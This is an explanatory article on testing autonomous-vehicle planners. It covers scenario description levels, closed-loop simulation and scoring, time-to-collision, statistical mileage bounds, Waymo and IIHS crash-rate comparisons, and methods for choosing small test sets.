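# Scenario-based testing of autonomous vehicle planners in rare and dangerous interactions

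## Planners, scenarios and closed-loop simulation

In scenario-based testing, engineers put a self-driving vehicle, or its driving software inside a simulator, into chosen traffic situations and check how it behaves in each. The alternative is to drive and wait for difficult situations to occur. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) rejected that as economically unacceptable for the higher levels of automation. The situations of most interest are rare and dangerous ones in which other drivers respond to what the vehicle does.

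The cut-in is a typical case. A self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A second car joins from a slip road, pulls in front at a lower speed, and brakes because traffic ahead is slowing. The self-driving car is the ego vehicle, the one under test. The whole event is a scenario, which the ISO vocabulary standard *Road vehicles* (2022) defines as a sequence of scenes. A scene is a snapshot of the road, everyone on it and the relations between them.

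### What a planner does

The planner is the software that decides where the ego vehicle goes next. It takes in the perceived positions and speeds of other road users, a map, the state of the traffic lights and a route, and returns a trajectory. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents the nuPlan benchmark, built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. In nuPlan, a trajectory is a list of poses, each a position and a heading at a set future time. A separate controller converts the poses into motion that is physically possible for a car.

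A planner could respond to a merging car by easing off, braking firmly or moving to the next lane. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) stress in *SafePlanner* that one situation may allow several reasonable behaviours. That makes it hard to call any single trajectory the right answer.

Rule-based planners follow procedures that engineers wrote by hand. In Baidu Apollo, the open-source driving system that Kim and colleagues tested, the planner starts each cycle by classifying the situation as one of 14 types, such as lane following or an unprotected turn. The type depends only on the ego vehicle and its fixed surroundings, so when another car cuts in, the type remains lane following and lower-level routines have to handle the new car. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) describes how PDM-Closed, a research planner, generates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three lateral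 positions, simulates each, and keeps the one that scores best on rule compliance, progress and comfort. PDM-Closed assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity. If a car cuts in and brakes, this forecast is too optimistic, and the planner corrects it only when it replans in the next cycle.

Learned planners are neural networks that acquire their behaviour from data. Many imitate recorded human driving, while others learn by trial and error in a simulator. They adapt well to varied traffic, but engineers find them hard to inspect. A known weakness of imitation is that a small error takes the car into a position the recorded drivers never reached, where the network's next output is likely to be worse. Some learned planners also handle perception, so that a single trained system turns camera images into a trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan,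 Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these designs.

Hybrid planners usually combine rules with a neural network by letting the rules check or correct the network's output. Le Large and colleagues' Mosaic takes one trajectory from a learning-based planner and another from PDM-Closed, rejects any that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, and scores the rest. If both trajectories fail the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

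### Four levels of scenario description

Engineers write down a cut-in at four levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is ordinary language: "a car joins ahead of the ego vehicle and brakes".
- An abstract scenario expresses the intended relations in a formal language that software can read, without fixing the place or the numbers. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for writing scenarios, gives the example "An aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle."
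- A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each a range.
- A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, and a simulator can run it.

The scheme developed around PEGASUS, a German project that ran from January 2016 to June 2019 and sought common methods for approving highly automated driving. DLR's *PEGASUS* lists 17 participants, including BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch. BASt, the federal highway research institute, puts the budget at 34.5 million euros and says the project used a motorway chauffeur as its example system. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the history by tracing all four levels to PEGASUS. Menzel and colleagues, at the Technische Universität Braunschweig, defined the functional, logical and concrete levels, and thanked PEGASUS members for discussion and feedback. *On Scenario Formalisms for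 Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates the first definition of the abstract scenario to 2021, and Neurohr (2023) counts it among the contributions of VVM, another German project.

The cut-in becomes a logical scenario with three parameters, and choosing a value for each makes it a concrete scenario. The ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s until its planner changes its speed.

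| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 50 m | 20 m |
| Speed difference (ego minus other car) | −5 to 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Braking of the other car from then on | 0 to 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

A logical scenario's parameter ranges are continuous, so they contain infinitely many concrete scenarios. Menzel and colleagues also let a logical scenario include conditions that link parameters, as well as probability distributions over the ranges. According to Neurohr and colleagues, practitioners have not adopted the conditions. Without them, values from independent ranges can combine into cases that no real car could drive.

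In a concrete scenario, engineers can fix the starting values and the rules for how the other cars move before the test, but the planner determines the ego vehicle's path during the test. Engineers also have to add pass/fail criteria, which turn the scenario into what *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) calls a test case.

### One closed-loop run

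In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions change what happens next. The simulator starts with the joining car 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 5 m/s slower. The planner receives this scene and returns a trajectory. The controller and a simple model of vehicle motion then move the ego vehicle along that trajectory for a short step, say 0.1 seconds. Next, the joining car brakes at 2 m/s² as scripted, and a car behind the ego vehicle slows if the ego vehicle has slowed. The planner receives the new scene, with the gap now 19.5 metres, and the cycle repeats until the situation resolves or the cars collide.

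Reactive agents are simulated road users that respond to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan, they are cars that keep to the centre of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on the gap and speed difference to the car in front. This is a crude approximation of a human driver. Pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model.

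At the end the simulator scores the run. NuPlan multiplies a set of pass-or-fail factors $m_i$ by a weighted average of finer scores $s_j$:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

nuPlan scores a closed-loop run by multiplying a weighted average by factors for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. The average gives weight 5 each to time to collision and progress along the route, 4 to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² to avoid a merging car, it exceeds nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² and loses the comfort points. With full marks elsewhere, the run scores 14/16, or 0.875. If the collision factor were 0, the whole score would be 0.

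Bench2Drive, by contrast, takes the share of the route completed and multiplies it by 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and, under one of its two protocols, by 0.70 for driving too slowly (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). These penalties are similar, although a safety engineer would penalize a collision much more heavily than slow driving.

### Open-loop comparison and replayed traffic

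An open-loop test never lets the planner drive. It presents a recorded scene and compares the planned path with the one the human driver took. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between planned positions $\hat p_t$ and recorded positions $p_t$ over $T$ time steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert$$

Scoring planners by their distance from a human driver's recorded path can penalise safe manoeuvres. If the human braked for a merging car, a planner that safely moves to a free lane instead ends up at least a lane's width, about 3.5 metres, from that path and scores poorly. A planner that also brakes but ends up two metres further forward scores better, although those two metres may determine whether the cars collide.

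*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that planners on nuPlan achieved good open-loop results partly by sacrificing closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues compared seven systems and found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score. The system with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-lowest driving score.

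Open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better when they are based on whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays within road boundaries and makes progress, rather than on how closely it resembles human driving. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between such a score and the closed-loop result, though they compared only eight systems and the two rankings still differed. SafeDrive, which had the best collision scores, came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to penalties for slow driving, but the protocol they used for this comparison excludes minimum-speed penalties from the driving score, so their explanation is doubtful.

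A closed-loop test can also use replayed traffic, where the planner controls the ego vehicle and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works well as long as the planner drives roughly as the recorded driver did. If the ego vehicle brakes harder, the car behind does not slow down in response and may hit it, even though an attentive driver would have prevented the collision. Similarly, a car that merged because the recorded driver made room will merge again even when the planner makes none.

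Recorded human driving, by contrast, scores lower when the surrounding traffic reacts. Le Large and colleagues list a nuPlan score of 93.53 out of 100 for the human drivers' recorded paths in replayed traffic and 80.32 in reactive traffic. The paths are identical in both tests, but the reactive cars no longer do what the human drivers were responding to.

### Minimum distance and time to collision

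Two simple measures describe how close a run came to a crash. Minimum distance, as *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) defines it, is the smallest gap between the ego vehicle's footprint and that of any other road user. Time to collision is the time left before impact if both vehicles hold their speeds:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

When the joining car enters the lane, the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 seconds. This overestimates the time available, because the joining car is braking. If the ego vehicle does nothing, the gap after $t$ seconds is $20 - 5t - t^2$ metres, which reaches zero after 2.6 seconds.

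If the ego vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s² after one second, the gap at that point is 14 metres, the closing speed has risen to 7 m/s, and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The closing speed then falls at 6 − 2 = 4 m/s², so the ego vehicle gets another 7²/(2 × 4) = 6.1 metres closer to the car ahead before their speeds match. The minimum distance is 14 − 6.1 = 7.9 metres, and it would be much smaller with gentler braking.

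| Ego vehicle's response | Minimum distance | Lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m (collision after 2.6 s) | 0 s |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² after 1 s | 1.8 m | 1.3 s |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² after 1 s | 7.9 m | 2.0 s |

Minimum distance and time to collision can both mislead. A car that stops for no reason may still keep a good minimum distance, and a car following two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews these and other such measures and what each is suited to.

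### Rare, safety-critical and interactive

People who write about testing often use these three words together, but they describe different properties.

A scenario is rare if it seldom occurs in real traffic. A military transporter that merges 50 metres ahead and pulls away is rare, but nobody has to react to it. A scenario is safety-critical if it ends in a collision or near miss unless someone acts in time. Approaching the tail of a stationary queue is safety-critical, but it is common, and the queue does not respond to the ego vehicle. A scenario is interactive if the ego vehicle and another road user each change what they do because of the other. Suppose the ego vehicle slows for a driver on the slip road, who could have merged comfortably behind it but now merges in front. This interaction is common and puts neither of them in danger.

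The concrete cut-in scenario is safety-critical but not interactive, because the car cutting in brakes at 2 m/s² whatever the ego vehicle does. A reactive agent would have to control that car to make the scenario interactive.

*Criticality Assessment of Simulation-Based AV/ADAS Test Scenarios* (2022) grades scenarios by how hard the evasive manoeuvre is, from under-critical ones that may need no action to over-critical ones in which a crash is unavoidable. The logical scenario above contains both extremes. With a gap of 5 metres and a speed difference of 10 m/s, braking alone cannot prevent the crash, because even with instant braking at 8 m/s², the gap would have to shrink by 6.25 metres before the speeds matched.

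*Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018) calculates risk by multiplying how often each case occurs by the accident's probability and severity, then summing over all cases. In its illustration of a cut-in, the risk peaks at a speed difference of about 4 m/s and a gap of about 9 metres. Tighter cut-ins are individually more dangerous, but drivers make them less often.

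### Two senses of robustness

A planner is robust if it stays safe as other road users vary their behaviour. Let $d(\pi, b)$ be the minimum distance that planner $\pi$ keeps when the other driver behaves in manner $b$. Worst-case robustness is the smallest value over a set $B$ of behaviours, and average robustness is the expected result over a distribution $P$, expressed here as a collision probability:

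$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{b \in B} d(\pi, b) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{b \sim P}\left[d(\pi, b) = 0\right]$$

A worst-case result depends on which behaviours the engineer includes in the test set, while an average depends on how often real drivers behave in each way. If the joining car brakes at 2 m/s², the planner that brakes at 6 m/s² after one second keeps a gap of 7.9 metres. With everything else unchanged, the gap falls to 2.8 metres when the joining car brakes at 3 m/s², and the planner crashes when that car brakes at 4 m/s². If 999 out of 1,000 drivers in this position brake at 3 m/s² or less and one brakes at 4 m/s², the planner has a collision probability of 0.1 per cent but fails the worst-case test. If the engineer limits the set to braking of at most 3 m/s², the same planner passes that test with 2.8 metres to spare.

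## What ordinary driving shows about crash risk

Average robustness depends on how real drivers behave, so the direct way to estimate it is to drive the vehicle on public roads and count its crashes. This works for common events, but deaths are so rare per mile that even a record with no deaths is weak evidence until it covers a very large number of miles.

### Miles without a death

Assume that events of some kind occur independently at a true rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The number of events in $n$ miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If the true rate were $r$ or higher, that chance would be at most $e^{-rn}$. An engineer who wants confidence $C$ that the rate is below $r$ has to drive, without an event, until this chance has fallen to $1-C$:

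$$e^{-rn} = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

The zero-failure bound is the distance a vehicle must drive without an event to show that its event rate is no higher than an average driver's. At 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is 3.0, so the vehicle has to cover three times the distance in which an average driver would have one event. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives a distance of 275 million miles for the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At the 2024 rate of about 1.20, the distance falls to 250 million miles because a higher human death rate is easier to beat.

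The bound assumes a perfect record, and it shows only that the rate is below the human one. Estimating a death rate of about 1.09 to within 20% takes 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. To prove an improvement, Kalra and Paddock compared the human rate $\lambda_0$ with a lower assumed rate $\lambda_a$:

$$n = \lambda_a \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_a}\right)^2$$

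The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and correspond to 95% confidence (1.645) and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (0.842). With these values, a vehicle with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles, and one with a rate 5% below would need 215 billion. If a 50% chance of detection is enough, the 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. For a death rate half the human one, the formula gives about 1.1 billion miles at the 80% chance of detection. This last estimate is rough because only six or so deaths are expected over that distance, and the normal approximation is poor for such small numbers.

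Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, and the mileages shrink accordingly:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
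| Show a rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In 2016, test fleets were too small to drive any of the distances needed to assess death rates. Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the shortest of those distances.

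Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company gives a total of 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles takes about sixteen months, but driving 11 billion would take more than fifty years.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

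US operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to the federal government, and Waymo uses those reports to compare its cars with human drivers. For the human crash rates, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where its cars drive, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

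On this basis, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 95% figure compares three crashes with about 58 predicted by the benchmark, and the 82% figure compares about 180 with about 1,020.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo / expected | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / human | Reduction in injury crashes |
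|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 / 10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 / 33 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 / 10 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 / 3.6 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 / 1.9 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide, even with a count of only three. The 95% confidence interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% below the benchmark. The record in a single city can be too short to rule out chance. Atlanta's human benchmark is 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the zero-failure bound requires 13.6 million miles there. Waymo has driven 8.6 million, and an average human driver would have a 15% chance of driving that far without a serious crash. Waymo's record in Austin is just long enough to meet the bound.

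The percentages vary between cities mainly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's injury rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71.

These totals omit some crashes. If Waymo doesn't have the police report when it publishes, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of the serious-injury count, so the true number may be higher than three. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police databases list only vehicles that made contact. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an SUV tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The crash is not counted because neither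 vehicle touched the Waymo.

### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made the comparison another way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) merged duplicates among 1,692 federal crash records covering July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control, along with two that had no usable description. This left 736.

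For each crash, they read the operator's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a deployed airbag as a yes, but judged a police report unlikely if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 89 involved Waymo vehicles, including 64 with no driver.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Only 14 of the 64 crashes were known to have injured anyone, and Waymo's rate of such crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

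Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their coding is subjective. They call it conservative, but their own check casts some doubt on that. Police involvement appears in the federal records for 68% of the crashes they coded "yes", 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest. That adds up to about 180 crashes, more than the 159 they counted, though the two numbers need not match because police can attend a crash without filing a report. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate about 64% below the human rate.

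Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles.

The two comparisons disagree most in San Francisco, probably because they use different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, whereas Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference in Phoenix, where the figures are 1.33 and 1.95, but only a small part of the difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars at that time drove mostly in the denser city. Waymo's benchmark fits those streets better, but Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on how the company adjusts for location.

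Empty cars also lower the injury figures. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the result.

### Whether the bound for deaths applies

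At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo vehicles. NBC Bay Area described a San Francisco collision in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian, and that another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, lists a fatality and confirms that the automation was engaged. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions a fatal collision without a date or place, so there may be a third.

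The zero-failure bound therefore no longer applies, but it can be extended to a small number of events. With $k$ events, the engineer needs enough miles that a vehicle with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of $k$ or fewer. The expected number of events at that rate must reach 3.0 for $k=0$, 4.7 for $k=1$ and 6.3 for $k=2$. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, two events raise the requirement from 275 million to 578 million miles, about twice what Waymo has driven.

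This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because the figure of 1.09 counts deaths per mile, while the fleet record counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and one death can involve several vehicles. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four urban areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number in 271 million miles is six, and the chance of two or fewer is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If Waymo had a third fatal crash, the relevant chance would be that of three or fewer, which is 15%. The evidence somewhat favours Waymo but is not conclusive, and Waymo says that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

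Small counts can also make Waymo look less safe than human drivers. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the report, points out that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. That implies about three crashes, a count so small that the ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers may still be a fairer standard than all drivers, but Waymo says nobody publishes crash and mileage data for them across the full range of outcomes.

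### Koopman's objections

Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, has long criticised how companies use these figures. In an older post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he estimated that Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week at the time. That estimate is now out of date because the fleet has grown, but his later objections do not depend on fleet size.

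Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update, equipment change and new service area can make past miles less useful for predicting future crashes. An update can introduce a serious fault even when the average safety record is good.

Waymo responds that splitting its record by software version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent anyway. It decides whether a release is safe enough by completing a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, before deployment. Waymo thus largely concedes Koopman's point, since a version's crash record becomes available only after the decision to release it. A new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate was below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives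 that far in less than a month, but with passengers on board and other people nearby. Showing the same for deaths would take over a year, by which time Waymo would probably have changed the software again.

Earlier studies found crash rates 64% below the human level for Google's cars and 55% below for Waymo's. In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 68% below, and they take this as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding. They add that the result may not hold in new cities or for other companies, and that outperforming human drivers does not make a deployment "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

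Koopman also objects that an average can hide "risk hot spots". He imagines a country where autonomous cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. The public would be right to reject those cars despite the fall in deaths. Waymo's breakdown by crash type shows no sign of such a shift. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where the benchmark predicts 93, and 9 with cyclists, where it predicts 65. Narrower categories contain few crashes, so their estimates are uncertain. Teoh and colleagues counted three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Koopman counts blocking fire engines and passing school buses as safety failures, but these do not appear in injury statistics unless somebody is hurt.

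His last objection is that a crash can be avoidable even when another driver is at fault, for example when that driver runs a red light and the autonomous car sees it in time to stop but does not. This does not affect Waymo's totals, which include crashes regardless of fault, but it does affect how to read Understanding AI's review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and the reviewers judged fault to be mixed or unclear in only four.

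Rear-end crashes are also where Waymo's advantage is smallest. Its injury crashes of this type are 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos drove into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles drove into the back of Waymos 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes no difference. Waymos may brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it, or even a very good driver may be able to do little about a distracted driver behind. The crash counts fit both explanations. To separate them, an engineer would have to repeat the same approach with the same following driver and change only how the ego vehicle brakes, which requires a closed-loop test.

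Even then, a crash rate measures the safety of the whole vehicle. A collision may start with a missed detection, a routing error or advice from a remote assistant, and the rate doesn't show how much the planner contributed.

### How little interaction recorded driving contains

Recordings of ordinary driving hold far more detail than crash counts, but in most of them the other road users hardly respond to the ego vehicle. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, set out to measure this. Their question for each recorded scene is how differently the others would have moved if one vehicle had behaved differently:

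$$S(\xi) = \mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{F}(\xi),\ \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{G}(\xi))\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the recorded scene, $\mathcal{G}$ edits it, $\mathcal{F}$ is a neural network that predicts a distribution of future paths, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between two such distributions.

In the cut-in from the slip road, the network receives five seconds of history and predicts the next four. The edit replaces the ego vehicle's recent movement with a short piece of other real driving, such as a lane change, that stays on the road and causes no collision. If the network's prediction for the joining car changes from merging behind the ego vehicle to merging in front, the two predictions are far apart and the score is high. The prediction for a car on the opposite carriageway barely changes, so that car adds almost nothing to the score.

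Ding and colleagues tried several edits and distances. Editing the past generally worked better than editing the future, and the Wasserstein distance worked best. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one prediction into the other. A plain distance between the predicted average paths did clearly worse because it doesn't account for how likely each path is.

They applied the measure to nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and report that fewer than 10% of its scenarios involve significant interaction. The score is continuous, so the exact share depends on the cutoff, and nuScenes is a small dataset. Still, most of its scenes have low scores.

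To check the measure against human judgement, Ding and colleagues asked five people each to choose the more interactive scene in 1,000 pairs, then trained a model on these choices and used it to rank the whole validation set. The best versions of surprise potential had a rank correlation above 0.82 with that ranking. Simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle or the time to collision, stayed below 0.3. Two cars waiting side by side at a red light, for example, are very close but don't influence each other. The figure of 0.82 may somewhat overstate the agreement with human judgement, because the model that stands in for human judgement is also built on a motion-prediction network and could share some of the measure's errors.

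Interactive scenes are also harder for planners. Ding and colleagues sorted the validation scenes into five equal groups by score and ran two planners on them, one that keeps its lane and speed and one that learned from data. For both, the average time to collision fell as the score rose. An average over all recorded scenes therefore mostly reflects scenes in which the planner had little to do. Dangerous scenes are rarer still, a problem researchers call the curse of rarity.

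Ranking recordings by surprise potential helps an engineer find the useful scenes in a dataset, but not scenes that were never recorded. In the earlier cut-in example, the planner avoided a crash when the car cutting in braked at 3 m/s² but crashed when it braked at 4 m/s². If no driver in the dataset braked that hard after cutting in, the engineer won't find that failure by ranking the recordings.

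## Choosing a small test set from an unlimited range of behaviour

An engineer can construct scenarios that no recorded driver produced, such as a hard-braking cut-in. Choosing which scenarios to construct is difficult, because even a coarse description of one other driver's behaviour allows billions of them.

### How fast the number of scenarios grows

Suppose a neighbouring car takes one of 15 actions each second, for example one of five levels of acceleration or braking while steering left, right or straight on. Over 8 seconds it can follow $15^8$ paths, about 2.6 billion. A thousand computers, each running one simulation per second, would need a month to simulate them all. Adding a second car with the same choices raises the number to $15^{16}$, about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$, which would take the same computers about 200 million years.

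Real drivers steer and brake continuously, so even this count is a simplification. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) name the infinite number of behaviours within a single scenario as the main obstacle to finding a small representative test set. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) estimated that replacing the enormous test mileages needed for a statistical proof would take about ten times as many scenarios as they thought anyone could feasibly simulate.

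Reactive agents complicate the choice further because the same settings produce different traffic for different planners. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two versions of one system. The first version changes lane into a gap and gets too close to the car ahead. The second requires a larger gap and never changes lane in the same test, so the test gives no evidence about how it changes lane. Hauer and colleagues therefore want engineers to generate new tests for each version.

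### Ways to shrink the space

A grid replaces each continuous range with a few values. Ten values for each of the three cut-in parameters give 1,000 concrete scenarios, but with nine parameters the total is a billion. A grid also leaves the values between its points untested. In the earlier 20-metre cut-in, testing the joining car's braking in steps of 1 m/s² shows that the planner is safe at 3 m/s² and crashes at 4 m/s², but not that the crashes begin at about 3.4 m/s².

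Engineers can thin out a grid by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. For three parameters with ten values each, 100 tests are enough. Such a set finds every failure that depends on two values, but it can miss failures that need three. The crash at 4 m/s² is one of these:

| Gap | Speed difference | Braking of the joining car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m/s | 4 m/s² | Collision |
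| 30 m | 5 m/s | 4 m/s² | 2.8 m to spare |
| 20 m | 0 m/s | 4 m/s² | 14 m to spare |
| 20 m | 5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 7.9 m to spare |

The three safe runs between them contain every pair of values from the collision.

Another approach describes scenarios in words and picks descriptions that differ from one another. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe each road user by its manoeuvre and its position relative to the ego vehicle. With up to three other road users, this gives over a million combinations. For two cars and one pedestrian, they counted 3,232 feasible descriptions and selected 100 with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the description that differs most from those already chosen. Each description has seven attributes, and every unselected description differs from at least one selected description in at most two of them.

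Chang and colleagues regard a difference of two attributes as small, but each road user other than the ego vehicle has only two attributes. A car ahead that drives straight could therefore represent an oncoming car that turns left across the ego vehicle's path. The selection also lacks extreme events, such as a lead vehicle braking at full force, so Chang and colleagues added 27 near-accident scenarios that they reconstructed from reports of autonomous vehicle collisions in California.

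Crash records can also supply the categories. A pre-crash typology sorts accidents by what the vehicles were doing just before impact, such as changing lanes or following a car that brakes. Using these categories concentrates testing on situations known to cause harm. But most of the records involve human drivers, and a planner may fail in a situation that people handle easily. The categories also leave out the preceding seconds, when the drivers were responding to each other.

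Clustering lets an algorithm find the categories in recorded traffic. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into 64, 128 or 253 clusters. The scenes come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The network can generate a representative scene for each cluster, but this scene is roughly the average of the cluster's members, so it may not reflect an unusually tight cut-in grouped with ordinary ones. More clusters preserve more detail. The reconstruction error on scenes not used in training fell from 4.40 with 64 clusters to 2.70 with 253.

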